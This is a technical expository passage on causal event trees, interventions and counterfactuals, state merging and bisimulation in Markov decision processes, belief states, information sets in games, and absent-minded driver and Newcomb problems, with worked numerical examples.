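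The order of observing and intervening matters. If the alarm goes off by itself and somebody then presses the button, the probability of a fault stays at 0.69. If somebody presses the button first, hearing the alarm gives no information about a fault, and the probability stays at 0.2. Genewein and colleagues give a similar example, in which the two orders give probabilities of 5/8 and 3/5. They also state that interventions can come in any order, but this holds only if the interventions don't conflict. For example, forcing the alarm on and then off leaves the machine silent, but the reverse order leaves the alarm sounding.

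### Two orders with the same probabilities

Trees with the same outcome probabilities can imply different effects for the same intervention, as the disconnected alarm example showed. The table compares three such trees for a machine that the agent always tests: one with the machine's state first, one with the test result first, and one that determines both in a single step with four branches.

| Probability | State first | Result first | Both at once |
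|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, after hearing the alarm | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Fault, after forcing the alarm | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Alarm, after finding a fault | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Alarm, after causing a fault | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

Only the first column gives the correct result for both interventions. In the second tree, the alarm comes before the fault, so breaking the machine has no effect on the alarm. In the third tree, forcing an alarm means deleting the two silent branches at the root and rescaling the others, which is the same as conditioning.

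Leonelli and Varando call two trees causally equivalent if they give the same probabilities under every intervention on their variables. Causally equivalent trees always have the same model, but trees with the same model need not be causally equivalent. Two operations, the swap and the resize, connect trees with the same model. A swap doesn't change the effects of interventions on whole variables, because it only reverses the order of independent steps, but a resize can change them. Here, one resize turns the state-first tree into the single-step tree, and another turns that into the result-first tree.

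A modeller who wants to predict interventions therefore has to put each event after its causes.

### Algorithms for any event

Genewein and colleagues provide algorithms for conditioning, intervening and answering counterfactual questions about any event described with "and", "or", "not" and "comes before". The algorithms first find the earliest nodes at which the event becomes definitely true or definitely false. The event "the test is correct" becomes true at an alarm on a faulty machine or no alarm on a working one, and false at the other two nodes.

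The algorithm conditions on the event by removing every path through a false node and rescaling the probabilities across the whole tree. It intervenes by deleting the branches that lead to false nodes and rescaling only the remaining branches from the same parents. Forcing "the test is correct" therefore triggers the alarm on faulty machines and silences it on sound ones, which setting Result to a single value could not do. Testing is then worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6, as much as looking through the hatch in the earlier example.

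A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the alarm went off, and the agent wants to know whether it would have gone off on a sound machine. The algorithm conditions on the alarm, forces the machine to be sound, and restores the original chances for everything after that point. In the state-first tree, this gives a probability of 0.1.

The earlier version of the test has a perfect sensor and a noisy line that reverses one message in ten. Its tree could begin with whether the line reverses the message, followed by the machine's state and the result. Given an alarm, the probability that the line reversed the message is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. This information comes before the forced step, so the algorithm keeps it, and the answer is 0.31. The two trees give the same outcome probabilities, both without intervention and under every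 intervention on Machine or Result, so a translation that is correct for interventions may still be wrong for counterfactuals.

The algorithms visit each node at most once, so they are fast for a tree of manageable size. But they don't exploit the independence relations that keep calculations feasible in a large network.

### Causes that change direction

A tree can have $Y$ affect $Z$ on one branch and $Z$ affect $Y$ on another, as in an example from Genewein and colleagues. No single causal network on the same variables can represent this, because it would need a cycle.

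For instance, suppose a switch is equally likely to make server A or server B the primary. The primary fails with probability 0.1, and the other server fails exactly when the primary does. If somebody shuts down A, then B is certain to fail if A is the primary and fails with probability 0.1 otherwise, so B's overall probability of failure is 0.55. Shutting down B gives A the same probability of failure. A tree produces both probabilities by putting A before B on the branch where A is the primary, and B before A on the other branch.

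In the outcome probabilities, the two servers always fail together. A network with an arrow from A to B would therefore predict that shutting down A always brings down B, and that shutting down B leaves A with a failure probability of 0.1. If the arrow is reversed, the network makes the same errors with the servers swapped. One can correct this by giving each server two nodes, one for its state before synchronisation and one for its state afterwards. Shutting down a server then means fixing both of its nodes.

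### What merging gives up

An intervention on a variable normally forces the same value at every node in its intervention set. A tree also allows interventions at a single node, but merging nodes can rule some of these out. Which ones remain depends on how one merges. In the firm's problem with two alarm models, the alarm goes off on 24% of machines. The table shows three possible interventions:

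| Intervention | Machines with an alarm | Chain event graph | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set off every alarm | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Stop false alarms on model B only | 20% | No | Yes |
| Prevent faults on machines with model B only | 18% | Yes | No |

The tree can represent all three. The chain event graph can't represent the second because it has merged the nodes for sound machines with models A and B. The network can, because the two cases are separate rows in the table for Result. The chain event graph can represent the third because it still has separate nodes, but the network can't because it gives Machine a single distribution for both models. To represent the third, the network would need an arrow from Model to Machine.

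Riccomagno and Smith developed interventions on chain event graphs in *The causal manipulation of chain event graphs*. They call an intervention "positioned" if it never separates nodes that shared a position, and "staged" if it never separates nodes that shared a stage. Setting off every alarm is both positioned and staged. Preventing faults on model B is positioned but not staged, and stopping false alarms on model B is neither. The usual interventions on a network, which set a variable to one value, are always both.

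In one of their examples, a university randomly assigns a first-year student to share with each second-year student. Some students are English and some are Chinese. A survey finds that pairs of the same nationality are more satisfied, so the university decides to match them. The network has no arrow between the two students' nationalities, because the old allocation was random. Adding an arrow would let the network represent the new policy but would hide the independence under the old one. In the tree, the university forces a different branch at each of two nodes.

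Riccomagno and Smith also adapt the back-door criterion, a standard test for whether one can calculate an intervention's effect from data collected without it. Suppose that $Z$ is settled before the intervention and that, within each value of $Z$, the way the process reaches the forced positions doesn't bias the comparison. If $W$ is the event of reaching those positions, the probability of an outcome $y$ after the intervention is

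$$\sum_z \Pr(z)\,\Pr(y \mid z, W).$$

In a longer version of the university example, some students live off campus in one of two towns. The university plans to match students on campus and send everyone else to the more popular town. To predict overall satisfaction, it needs only the proportion of students on campus, the satisfaction of matched pairs, and the satisfaction of students already in that town. This assumes that English and Chinese pairs are equally satisfied, which the graph represents by putting them in one position.

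No graph can guarantee that a real intervention will leave the other probabilities unchanged. In another of their examples, the police either take a burglary suspect to court or release him. If release depends on whether a judge is available, forcing "taken to court" should not affect the chance of conviction among those tried. But if officials release suspects when the evidence looks weak, forcing it would bring weaker cases to court, and the predicted chance of conviction would be too high. Forcing an event also assumes that nothing earlier responds to it, which is questionable when a predictor reacts to an agent's choice.

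### Robins's tree graphs

Epidemiologists had a use for forced branches well before chain event graphs existed. James Robins trained as a doctor and helped to found an occupational health clinic at Yale. Lawyers in compensation cases regularly asked him whether chemicals at work had probably caused a worker's illness or death, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014). Most statisticians at the time thought only randomised trials could answer causal questions.

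Long-term studies of workers are hard to interpret because people who become ill often leave their jobs, so those with the most exposure tend to be the healthiest. Robins (1986) addressed this problem in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, using event trees that he called structured tree graphs.

Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate the method with HIV patients whom doctors may treat at two times. Between the two, the doctors measure each patient's count of CD4 immune cells. The tree splits on first treatment $a_1$, cell count $l$, second treatment $a_2$ and survival $y$, so it has 16 paths. To find the effect of a treatment plan, one forces the branches at the treatment nodes and keeps the other probabilities:

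$$\Pr(y \mid \mathrm{do}(a_1, a_2)) = \sum_l \Pr(l \mid a_1)\,\Pr(y \mid a_1, l, a_2).$$

Robins calls this the g-formula. Suppose everybody gets the first treatment, after which 60% have a high cell count. Doctors give the second treatment to 25% of these patients and to 75% of those with a low count. Among patients with a high count, 95% survive with the second treatment and 90% without it. Among those with a low count, 70% survive with it and 50% without it.

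| Second treatment | Survival among patients who received this option | Survival if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 78% | 85% |
| No | 83% | 74% |

The treatment helps both groups, but treated patients do worse on average because doctors mostly treat the sicker ones. Forcing the treatment removes the effect of this selection. A plan can also depend on the cell count, like a policy in a decision tree. Treating only patients with a low count gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%.

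The formula gives the correct effect if the doctors' decisions depend only on the recorded history and chance. *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment* (2010) points out that Robins's argument requires only that certain conditional distributions stay the same when the treatment plan changes. In a tree, this means that unforced branches keep their probabilities.

In *Association, Causation, and Marginal Structural Models*, Robins (1999) describes his theory as a way to turn causal questions into mathematical conjectures about event trees. He had shown by then that causal graphs of the kind developed by Judea Pearl and others are equivalent to a special case of this theory. Pearl's "do" notation is also close to Robins's earlier "g =" notation.

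### Single-world intervention graphs

In 2013, Thomas Richardson and Robins introduced single-world intervention graphs, which combine Robins's approach with Pearl's. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (Richardson and Robins, 2023) explains that these graphs split each variable targeted by the intervention into two halves. One half keeps the incoming arrows and represents the value the variable would naturally have taken, while the other keeps the outgoing arrows and has the forced value.

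If somebody sets off the machine's alarm by hand, the first half of Result records what the test would have shown without the intervention, and the second half is set to "alarm". The alarm would have gone off by itself for 26% of machines, and the probability of a fault among these is 0.69. Among the other 74%, it is 0.027. The probability of a fault after forcing the alarm is the weighted average, 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.027 ≈ 0.2.

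The first group also illustrates what Richardson and Robins call consistency, the principle that forcing a value that would have occurred anyway changes nothing. A tree can represent the same split by adding a second step, after the natural result, for what the agent hears. This step normally copies the natural result, and the intervention changes only this step.

Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020), in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, show that d-separation can be applied to these graphs to find the independences in Robins's 1986 tree model. This model assumes less than Pearl's usual one, which gives every variable its own independent source of randomness and so also restricts how one individual's outcomes under incompatible interventions relate to each other. For example, Pearl's model may link a patient's outcome with treatment to the same patient's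 outcome without it, although no experiment can observe both. In a complete graph, Pearl's model imposes 94 more constraints than Robins's for three two-valued variables and 32,423 more for four. The effects of ordinary interventions can be calculated in Robins's model without these extra constraints.

### Estimating effects with staged trees

*Staged Event Trees for Transparent Treatment Effect Estimation* uses staged trees to estimate treatment effects from data, with the recorded background variables first in the tree, then the treatment, then the outcome. To calculate the average effect, one replaces the treatment probabilities with those of a randomised trial and compares outcomes. Pooling data from groups in the same stage may reduce the variance of the estimate.

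One simulated example concerns a programme to prevent falls among elderly people. Every high-risk person whom doctors refer to a clinic gets the treatment, as do half of the other high-risk people and 10% of those at low risk. The tree shows at once that all the referred high-risk patients are treated, so the data contain nothing about what would happen to these patients without treatment. An ordinary causal graph doesn't show this, because its arrows are the same whether or not such a group exists.

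One can still estimate the effect by assuming that referral makes no difference to falls among people with the same treatment, risk and living situation. In the tree, these people then share a stage whether or not they were referred, and the estimate for untreated referred patients comes from other high-risk people. If doctors refer the frailest patients, the estimate will understate how often referred patients would fall without treatment.

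Analysts usually have to learn the colours from the data too. If they choose one tree and treat it as certain, they may understate the uncertainty in the effect. *Bayesian Causal Effect Estimation for Categorical Data using Staged Tree Models* avoids this by sampling many plausible trees, calculating the effect in each, and combining the results. One of its case studies concerns fetal monitoring and caesarean delivery, and the other concerns chemotherapy and heart problems in breast cancer patients. The method still takes the order of the variables as given and assumes that the data include every important common cause of treatment and outcome.

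## Merging histories and factoring states in sequential environments

An environment that runs for many steps is also a tree of histories. Suppose an administrator looks after ten servers, each either working or down. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes this type of problem as a classic example. The servers can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conditions on any day, so five days have 1,024⁵ possible histories, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, even without counting the administrator's actions.

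Two separate simplifications make this manageable. If only today's conditions affect what happens next, all histories that end in the same conditions have the same future, and merging them leaves 1,024 states. If each server's condition tomorrow also depends only on its own condition and one neighbour's today, a table with four rows describes each server. The ten servers then need 40 rows per action, whereas a table of the chances of moving between states has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or more than a million.

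### States and features

Merging histories produces a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s, a)$ for each step. The states resemble the positions of a chain event graph, but the MDP's transition graph can contain cycles because the servers may return to an earlier condition.

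A state has to include everything in the history that affects the future. If the administrator earns a bonus for a year without failures, the state must record both today's conditions and whether any server has failed. If the problem ends after five days, histories of different lengths have different futures, so the merged graph needs 1,024 nodes for each day. If the process continues indefinitely, the day doesn't matter and the infinite tree reduces to 1,024 nodes.

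Splitting the state into features produces a factored MDP. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual formula for $n$ features:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(s'_j \mid \mathrm{Pa}(s'_j)),$$

where the parents of each feature of the next state are a few current features and the action. This is a Bayesian network with two copies of each feature, one for today and one for tomorrow.

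Neither operation gives the result of the other, as two versions of the server problem show:

- Suppose the servers earn 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on for each day they work. Every state then has a different reward, so no two of the 1,024 states can merge. The factored form still needs only 40 rows per action.
- Suppose instead that the servers fail independently with the same probability, income depends only on how many are working, and the administrator can either wait or reboot all of them. States with the same number of working servers then have the same future, so the 1,024 states merge into 11. The factored form still has ten features and doesn't show that these states are equivalent.

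The 11 merged states also no longer show whether a particular server is working.

### The exact condition for merging states

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, report that Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig compared several notions of state equivalence in 2003 and judged stochastic bisimulation the most appropriate. An equivalence relation $\sim$ is a bisimulation if, whenever $s \sim t$, every action $a$ and every equivalence class $C$ satisfy

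$$R(s, a) = R(t, a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{u \in C} P(u \mid s, a) = \sum_{u \in C} P(u \mid t, a).$$

The two states must give the same reward and have the same chance of reaching each class, but they don't need the same chance of reaching each individual state. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to "lumpability", a condition from 1960 for grouping the states of a process without actions.

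The definition compares actions by name. If the administrator had to choose one server to reboot at a time, "reboot server 3" would help in some states with nine working servers and be useless in others. Those states would no longer be bisimilar, although renaming the servers would turn one such state into another.

### Refining a partition

The condition looks circular, because one needs the classes to check whether two states belong in the same class. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by starting with classes that are too large and splitting them:

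1. Put two states in the same block if they have the same reward for every action.
2. Look for an action and two blocks $B$ and $C$ such that the states in $C$ have different chances of moving into $B$. Split $C$ into groups with equal chances.
3. Repeat step 2 until no block needs splitting.

A machine is either working or broken, its depot either stocks spares for it or doesn't, and its casing is either red or green, which gives eight states. The stock and the colour never change. A working machine earns 10 a day and breaks down by the next day with probability 0.2. Each day the agent can wait or pay 4 for a repair. A broken machine stays broken if the agent waits. A repair fixes it by the next day with probability 0.9 if there are spares and 0.1 if there aren't. A repair does nothing to a working machine.

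| Round | Blocks | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Working; broken | Different rewards |
| 1 | Working; broken with spares; broken without spares | Repair succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.1 |
| 2 | Working with spares; working without spares; broken with spares; broken without spares | A breakdown now leads to different blocks |

No further split is necessary, so the eight states merge into four. The colour never causes a split.

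The procedure for chain event graphs starts instead with separate nodes and merges them from the leaves, which would not work here because the graph has no leaves. A red machine's states lead only to other red states and a green machine's only to green ones, so a procedure that requires them to reach a common node before merging would never merge anything.

Dean and Givan prove that every split is necessary, because two states with different chances of reaching a block can't share a class in the final partition. The order of the splits therefore doesn't matter, and the result is the unique coarsest partition that meets the condition. They also prove that an optimal policy for the merged model is optimal for the original. According to Ferns and colleagues, the computation takes on the order of $|A||S|^3$ operations for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions.

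### Merges that suit only some policies

Suppose that a reward tomorrow is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward today. If the agent never repairs the machine, the value $V$ of a working machine satisfies $V = 10 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times V$, which gives 35.7 with or without spares. Merging the four classes into "working" and "broken" is therefore exact for this policy. It is wrong for a policy that repairs the machine whenever it breaks:

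| Policy | Value of a working machine with spares | Value without spares |
|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Repair whenever broken | 76.9 | 31.9 |

The two-state model can't represent the best policy, which repairs a broken machine only if the depot has spares. If half of all machines have spares, averaging the probabilities gives a merged model with a repair probability of 0.5, in which the second policy has a value of 65.5, but the true average is 54.4. The values differ because repair attempts are independent in the merged model, whereas a repair that fails for lack of spares will probably fail again the next day.

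*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses policy-dependent merging deliberately. Its method weights differences in rewards and transitions by how often a chosen policy visits each state. This can produce much smaller models, but a different policy may lead to different merges.

One can also merge states that have the same best action. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* includes this among five kinds of merge, which range from preserving the whole one-step model to preserving only the optimal choice. In the machine example, this merge leaves two classes, "repair" for broken machines with spares and "wait" for everything else. The "wait" class contains states worth 76.9, 35.7 and 0, so it can't be used to decide how much to pay for stocking spares. The merge also depends on the price of a repair. If the price fell from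 4 to 3, the agent should repair machines without spares too, so the two classes would be wrong, while the four bisimulation classes would stay the same.

### Small differences and longer actions

Bisimulation requires exact equality, which makes it fragile. If red machines break down with probability 0.201 instead of 0.2, working red machines split from working green ones. Repairs then lead to different classes, so the broken machines split as well, and all eight states end up in separate classes. Yet under the policy of never repairing, the value of a working red machine falls by only about 0.3%.

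Ferns and colleagues therefore define a distance between states. It is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it grows smoothly with differences in their rewards and transition probabilities. It also bounds how much the states' optimal values can differ.

Allowing approximate merges makes it harder to find the smallest model, however. Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this problem is NP-hard even when the MDP is written out as a full table. Part of the difficulty is that one state can be close to a second, and the second close to a third, while the first and third are too far apart to merge.

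Which states can merge also depends on which actions the agent chooses between. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) replaces single actions with skills, which are policies that run for several steps. Two states can merge if the same skills are available in both and each skill gives the same expected reward and the same discounted chance of ending in each class of merged states. For example, a driver choosing whether to turn left needs to know which lane the car is in, but a driver who only chooses which shop to drive to may need just a rough location, because the skill includes choosing lanes.

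Huang and colleagues prove that joining skills into longer ones never invalidates a merge and may allow more merges. In their navigation experiments, the planner's state needed less information as skills became longer. The optimality guarantee covers only policies built from the chosen skills, so an agent that goes back to choosing individual steps may need the distinctions it dropped.

### Trees and decision diagrams

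A factored model avoids listing every state, but the standard way of solving an MDP still calculates a value for each one. Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt (2000), in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations*, represent the probabilities, rewards, policies and values as trees, so all the states that reach the same leaf share one calculation.

*SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 2013) replaces the trees with decision diagrams, which merge identical subtrees. Trees become larger than necessary when several conditions lead to the same result, because they repeat that result on each branch. In the paper's example, a factory robot tries to bolt two parts together. Whether the parts end up connected depends on seven two-valued features, so a full table needs 128 rows. A tree needs 11 internal nodes and 12 leaves, while the diagram needs seven internal nodes and two leaves,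 one for probability 0.9 and one for 0.

The algorithm computes values without listing the states. It begins with a diagram of the rewards, which in the factory example depend on only two features (whether the parts are connected and whether they are painted). For each action, it multiplies in the diagrams for the next step's features and sums those features out, which leaves the expected future value as a function of the current features. It then discounts this value, adds the reward, takes the best action at each leaf and repeats. Hoey and colleagues solved problems with up to 63 million states this way, and the diagrams for the optimal values had up to 30 times fewer nodes than the corresponding trees.

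A small factored model can still have a complicated value function. In a ring of ten servers where each depends on itself and one neighbour, a server's condition tomorrow depends on two servers today, its condition the day after depends on three, and its condition nine days ahead depends on all ten. Boutilier and colleagues report that their method performs poorly on some classes of problem.

Bisimulation classes may also have no short description in terms of the features. In the version with identical servers, the class "exactly five servers work" contains 252 states. Telling the classes apart requires the status of every server, and a tree that counts the working servers needs 1,024 leaves. A decision diagram needs only 55 internal nodes and 11 leaves, because it merges all branches with the same number of working servers so far. The simplest solution is to add a feature for the number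 of working servers, but nothing in the original list of features suggests it.

Dean and Givan consider partitions that keep some features and ignore the rest, and note that most partitions don't have this form. With three two-valued features, for example, there are eight such partitions out of 4,140 ways to group the eight states. Logical formulas can describe any class of states, but they prove that finding the coarsest bisimulation expressed as formulas is NP-hard, even if the final description is short.

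Diagrams must test the features in the same order on every path, so some functions need a diagram exponentially larger than a well-chosen tree. Hoey and colleagues' initial results suggested that such cases are unlikely in most practical problems.

### Why the latest observation is not a state

We have so far assumed that the agent observes the full state. If it doesn't, its policy can depend only on what it has observed and done, which *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls the observable history. Histories that end with the same observation may have different futures, so sharing a last observation is not enough to justify merging them.

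In an example from *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a robot checks a mailbox with an unreliable sensor. The sensor reports mail with probability 0.92 if there is some and 0.05 if there isn't. If the box is empty, mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step. Suppose that the probability of mail is 0.2 at the robot's first check, and that it checks twice:

| First reading | Second reading | Probability of mail |
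|---|---|---|
| Mail | No mail | 0.34 |
| No mail | No mail | 0.02 |
| No mail | Mail | 0.84 |

The first two histories end with the same reading. But if trying to collect the mail gives a reward of −1 and delivering it gives a reward of 5, the robot should try after the first history and not after the second.

What can replace the history is a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. If the agent has belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, its new belief is

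$$b'(s') \propto \Pr(o \mid a, s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum accounts for possible changes, and the first factor applies Bayes' theorem to the observation. The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future, so histories with the same belief can merge. If there is a deadline, they must also have the same time left. Merging them gives an MDP whose states are beliefs.

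How much this saves depends on the problem. If no mail could arrive between checks, the order of the readings wouldn't matter, and the 1,024 possible histories of ten readings would lead to just 11 beliefs. Because mail can arrive, later readings count for more, and far fewer histories share a belief. Boutilier and Poole point out in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* that belief states remove the need to consider past history explicitly but require a lot of computation. They use factored models to reduce that computation.

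Histories with different beliefs can sometimes merge too. The robot's uncertainty about the mailbox's colour doesn't matter if the colour affects neither its rewards nor anything else it needs to predict. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) applies bisimulation to histories instead of states, and the coarsest such bisimulation ignores these distractions.

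Applying bisimulation to the hidden states can miss merges of this kind. Suppose one machine secretly tosses a coin today and shows the result tomorrow, while another waits until tomorrow to toss it. The agent can't tell the machines apart, because they produce the same observations with the same probabilities. But their starting states are not bisimilar, because only the first machine can enter a hidden state today in which heads is certain. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that the relationship between bisimilarity and producing the same observations depends on how much the agent can observe and in what way.

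### Rebuilding information sets from observations

With several players, a belief about the hidden state is harder to calculate because it depends on the other players' policies. When an opponent bets in poker, the probability that they have a strong hand depends on how often they bluff. Information sets avoid this problem because they contain no probabilities, but drawing them by hand is impractical in a large game.

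*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) derives them from a factored-observation stochastic game. This model has world states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, like an MDP with several players. After every transition, each player receives an observation with a private part and a public part. "Factored" refers to this division, not to features of the state.

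A player's information state is the sequence of its own observations and actions. To get the tree, one unrolls the game into all its possible histories. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are in the same information set of player $i$ if and only if

$$s_i(h) = s_i(h'),$$

where $s_i(h)$ is player $i$'s information state after $h$. In the original machine problem, "faulty, test, alarm" and "sound, test, alarm" both give the agent the sequence "test, alarm", so they share an information set. The modeller only has to specify what the agent observes at each step.

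This construction always gives a tree with perfect recall, because the sequence records everything the player has seen and done. In the shipping problem, it would put the two Tuesday nodes in different information sets. Kovařík and colleagues suggest adding forgetting separately, either as a property of the agent or by merging information sets in the finished tree.

The construction also lets players count the steps, since they observe something after each one, and this excludes some unusual trees. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two players moves first, and neither can tell whether the other has already moved. Each player has one information set, which comes before the other player's on one branch and after it on the other, so the two sets can't be assigned consistent times. Kovařík and colleagues call a tree timeable if its information sets can be assigned consistent times, and prove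 that every timeable tree with perfect recall comes from some factored-observation game.

The game can't always be recovered from the tree. Traditional information sets describe a player's knowledge only at that player's turns, so two games that differ in what players know at other times can have the same tree. Public information can be lost in the same way. Kovařík and colleagues applied an earlier method for reconstructing public information to a hand of Texas hold 'em and found five public states along a history where one would expect 12.

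Players can use public information to split a large game into parts and solve each part mostly on its own. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses the model for this purpose and treats a public state as the information set of an outside observer who sees nothing private. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses the same model.

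*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) applies a related idea to teams whose members know different things. It replaces each team with a single perfect-recall player whose information sets correspond to beliefs. A belief here is a set of tree nodes that the team can't tell apart using only its shared information, with no probabilities assigned to the nodes.

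## Predictors, copies of the agent and forgetting

The trees that Kovařík and colleagues build from observations always have perfect recall, so no player faces the same choice twice without noticing. In the absent-minded driver problem, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein discussed in a 1997 paper, a player can face the same choice twice without noticing. A driver on a highway passes two exits. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both. The exits look alike, and a driver who reaches the second doesn't remember passing the first.

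Both exits are in one information set, so the driver needs a single rule for both. If she continues with probability $p$ at each exit, her expected payoff is

$$V(p) = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 + p^2\cdot 1 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The derivative, $4 - 6p$, is zero at $p = 2/3$, where the expected payoff is 4/3. The best fixed choice is to continue at both exits, with a payoff of 1. Picking between the two fixed choices with a coin toss before the trip can't raise the average above 1. In the shipping game, by contrast, a single toss beforehand did better than a separate toss each day.

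One might worry that the driver would want to abandon this plan when she reaches an exit. On an average trip she reaches the first exit once and the second 2/3 of a time, so if every arrival counts equally, she is at the first exit with probability 0.6. Exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now, and following the plan at any later exit, is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. She therefore has no reason to deviate. (These values exceed 4/3 because trips that reach both exits count twice.)

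### One policy and two occasions

The driver's tree breaks the rule that no path may cross an intervention set more than once. On the path that has payoff 4, a single decision node would have to take both the values "continue" and "exit". Using two decision nodes doesn't work either, because the agent could then plan to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, which gives a payoff of 4 every time.

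Hammond and colleagues fix this in an appendix. They use one decision node, $D$, for the policy and a chance node for each occasion on which the policy acts. For the driver, arrows run from $D$ to both $X_1$ and $X_2$, the outcomes at the two exits. Another arrow runs from $X_1$ to $X_2$, because she reaches the second exit only if she passes the first.

| First exit | Second exit | Probability | Probability if $D = 2/3$ | Payoff |
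|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | – | $1-p$ | 3/9 | 0 |
| Continue | Exit | $p(1-p)$ | 2/9 | 4 |
| Continue | Continue | $p^2$ | 4/9 | 1 |

For this to work, the value of $D$ has to be the continuation probability. If $D$ were a single randomly drawn action used on both occasions, the driver's payoff could never exceed 1.

Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, represent the same idea differently. They give each variable an extra parent for its probabilities or decision rule, and each arrow from a decision rule to a decision stands for an independent draw from that rule. The driver's two decisions share one such parent. This separates two kinds of forgetting that look identical in an ordinary influence diagram. In the shipping game, the agent forgets which road it used on Monday but knows that today is Tuesday, so it has a separate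 rule for each day. Fox and colleagues call such an agent forgetful. If it also forgot what day it was, it would have to use the same rule on both days and would be absent-minded, like the driver.

### Newcomb's problem with a simulation

In Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses between taking an opaque box and taking both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, so it recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what they contain. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what it indicates, so it recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so indicates that the million is there.

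Suppose the predictor predicts by simulating the agent. The tree then starts with the simulated choice, which determines the contents of the opaque box, and the real choice follows. If the agent can't tell whether it is in the simulation, all three decision nodes are in one information set, and every path passes through that set twice. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) justifies this grouping by arguing that an agent doesn't differ in principle from an automaton that works identically.

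Hammond and colleagues' repair applies here too. The policy node has arrows to the simulated choice and the real one, the simulated choice determines what is in the box, and the box and the real choice determine the payoff. Their procedure would also add an arrow from the simulated choice to the real one, but that arrow is unnecessary because the simulated choice doesn't affect the real one.

The repaired graph assumes that the simulation makes its own independent draw from the policy. A predictor might instead foresee how the agent's coin will land and so always match the real choice. To show this, one adds a node for the coin toss, with arrows to both the prediction and the choice. Let $p$ be the probability of taking one box:

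| Prediction | Real choice | Payoff | Probability if the predictor reruns the policy | Probability if it copies the real choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $p^2$ | $p$ |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $p(1-p)$ | 0 |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 | $p(1-p)$ | 0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | $(1-p)^2$ | $1-p$ |

The average payoff is 1,000 + 999,000$p$ dollars in both cases, so the agent should always take one box. The difference between rerunning and copying affects only the spread of outcomes here, but in other problems it changes the best policy. Suppose the predictor puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts the agent won't choose. An agent that tosses a fair coin wins half the time if the predictor reruns the policy, but no policy ever wins if the predictor copies the real choice.

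Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that an agent in Newcomb's problem may also do best to randomise if the predictor relies on several unreliable simulations. In a simple case, the predictor runs three independent simulations and follows the majority, so the opaque box stays full if only one of them takes both boxes. With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box and $1 million in the opaque one, the agent should take both boxes about one time in 6,000, for an average gain of eight cents. With $500,000 in the transparent box, it should take both about 9% of the time, for an average gain of about $22,000. If the predictor copied the real choice, randomising would gain nothing.

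### Predictors that simulations can't reproduce

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study which predictors one can replace with simulations. In one of their examples, a woman who cooperates with probability $p$ believes that her twin will cooperate with probability

$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3.$$

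This is the same as if the twin ran three simulations of her, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Simulations can replace a response exactly only if the response is a suitable polynomial in the agent's probabilities. Enough simulations can approximate any other continuous response as closely as one likes.

A sudden jump in the predictor's response is harder to represent. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if the agent is certain to take one box and leaves it empty otherwise. No finite number of independent simulations can distinguish a probability of 1 from one that is almost 1, so a tree that represents the predictor by copies of the agent can't describe this problem exactly. A graph with a policy node can describe it exactly, because the prediction can be any function of the policy.

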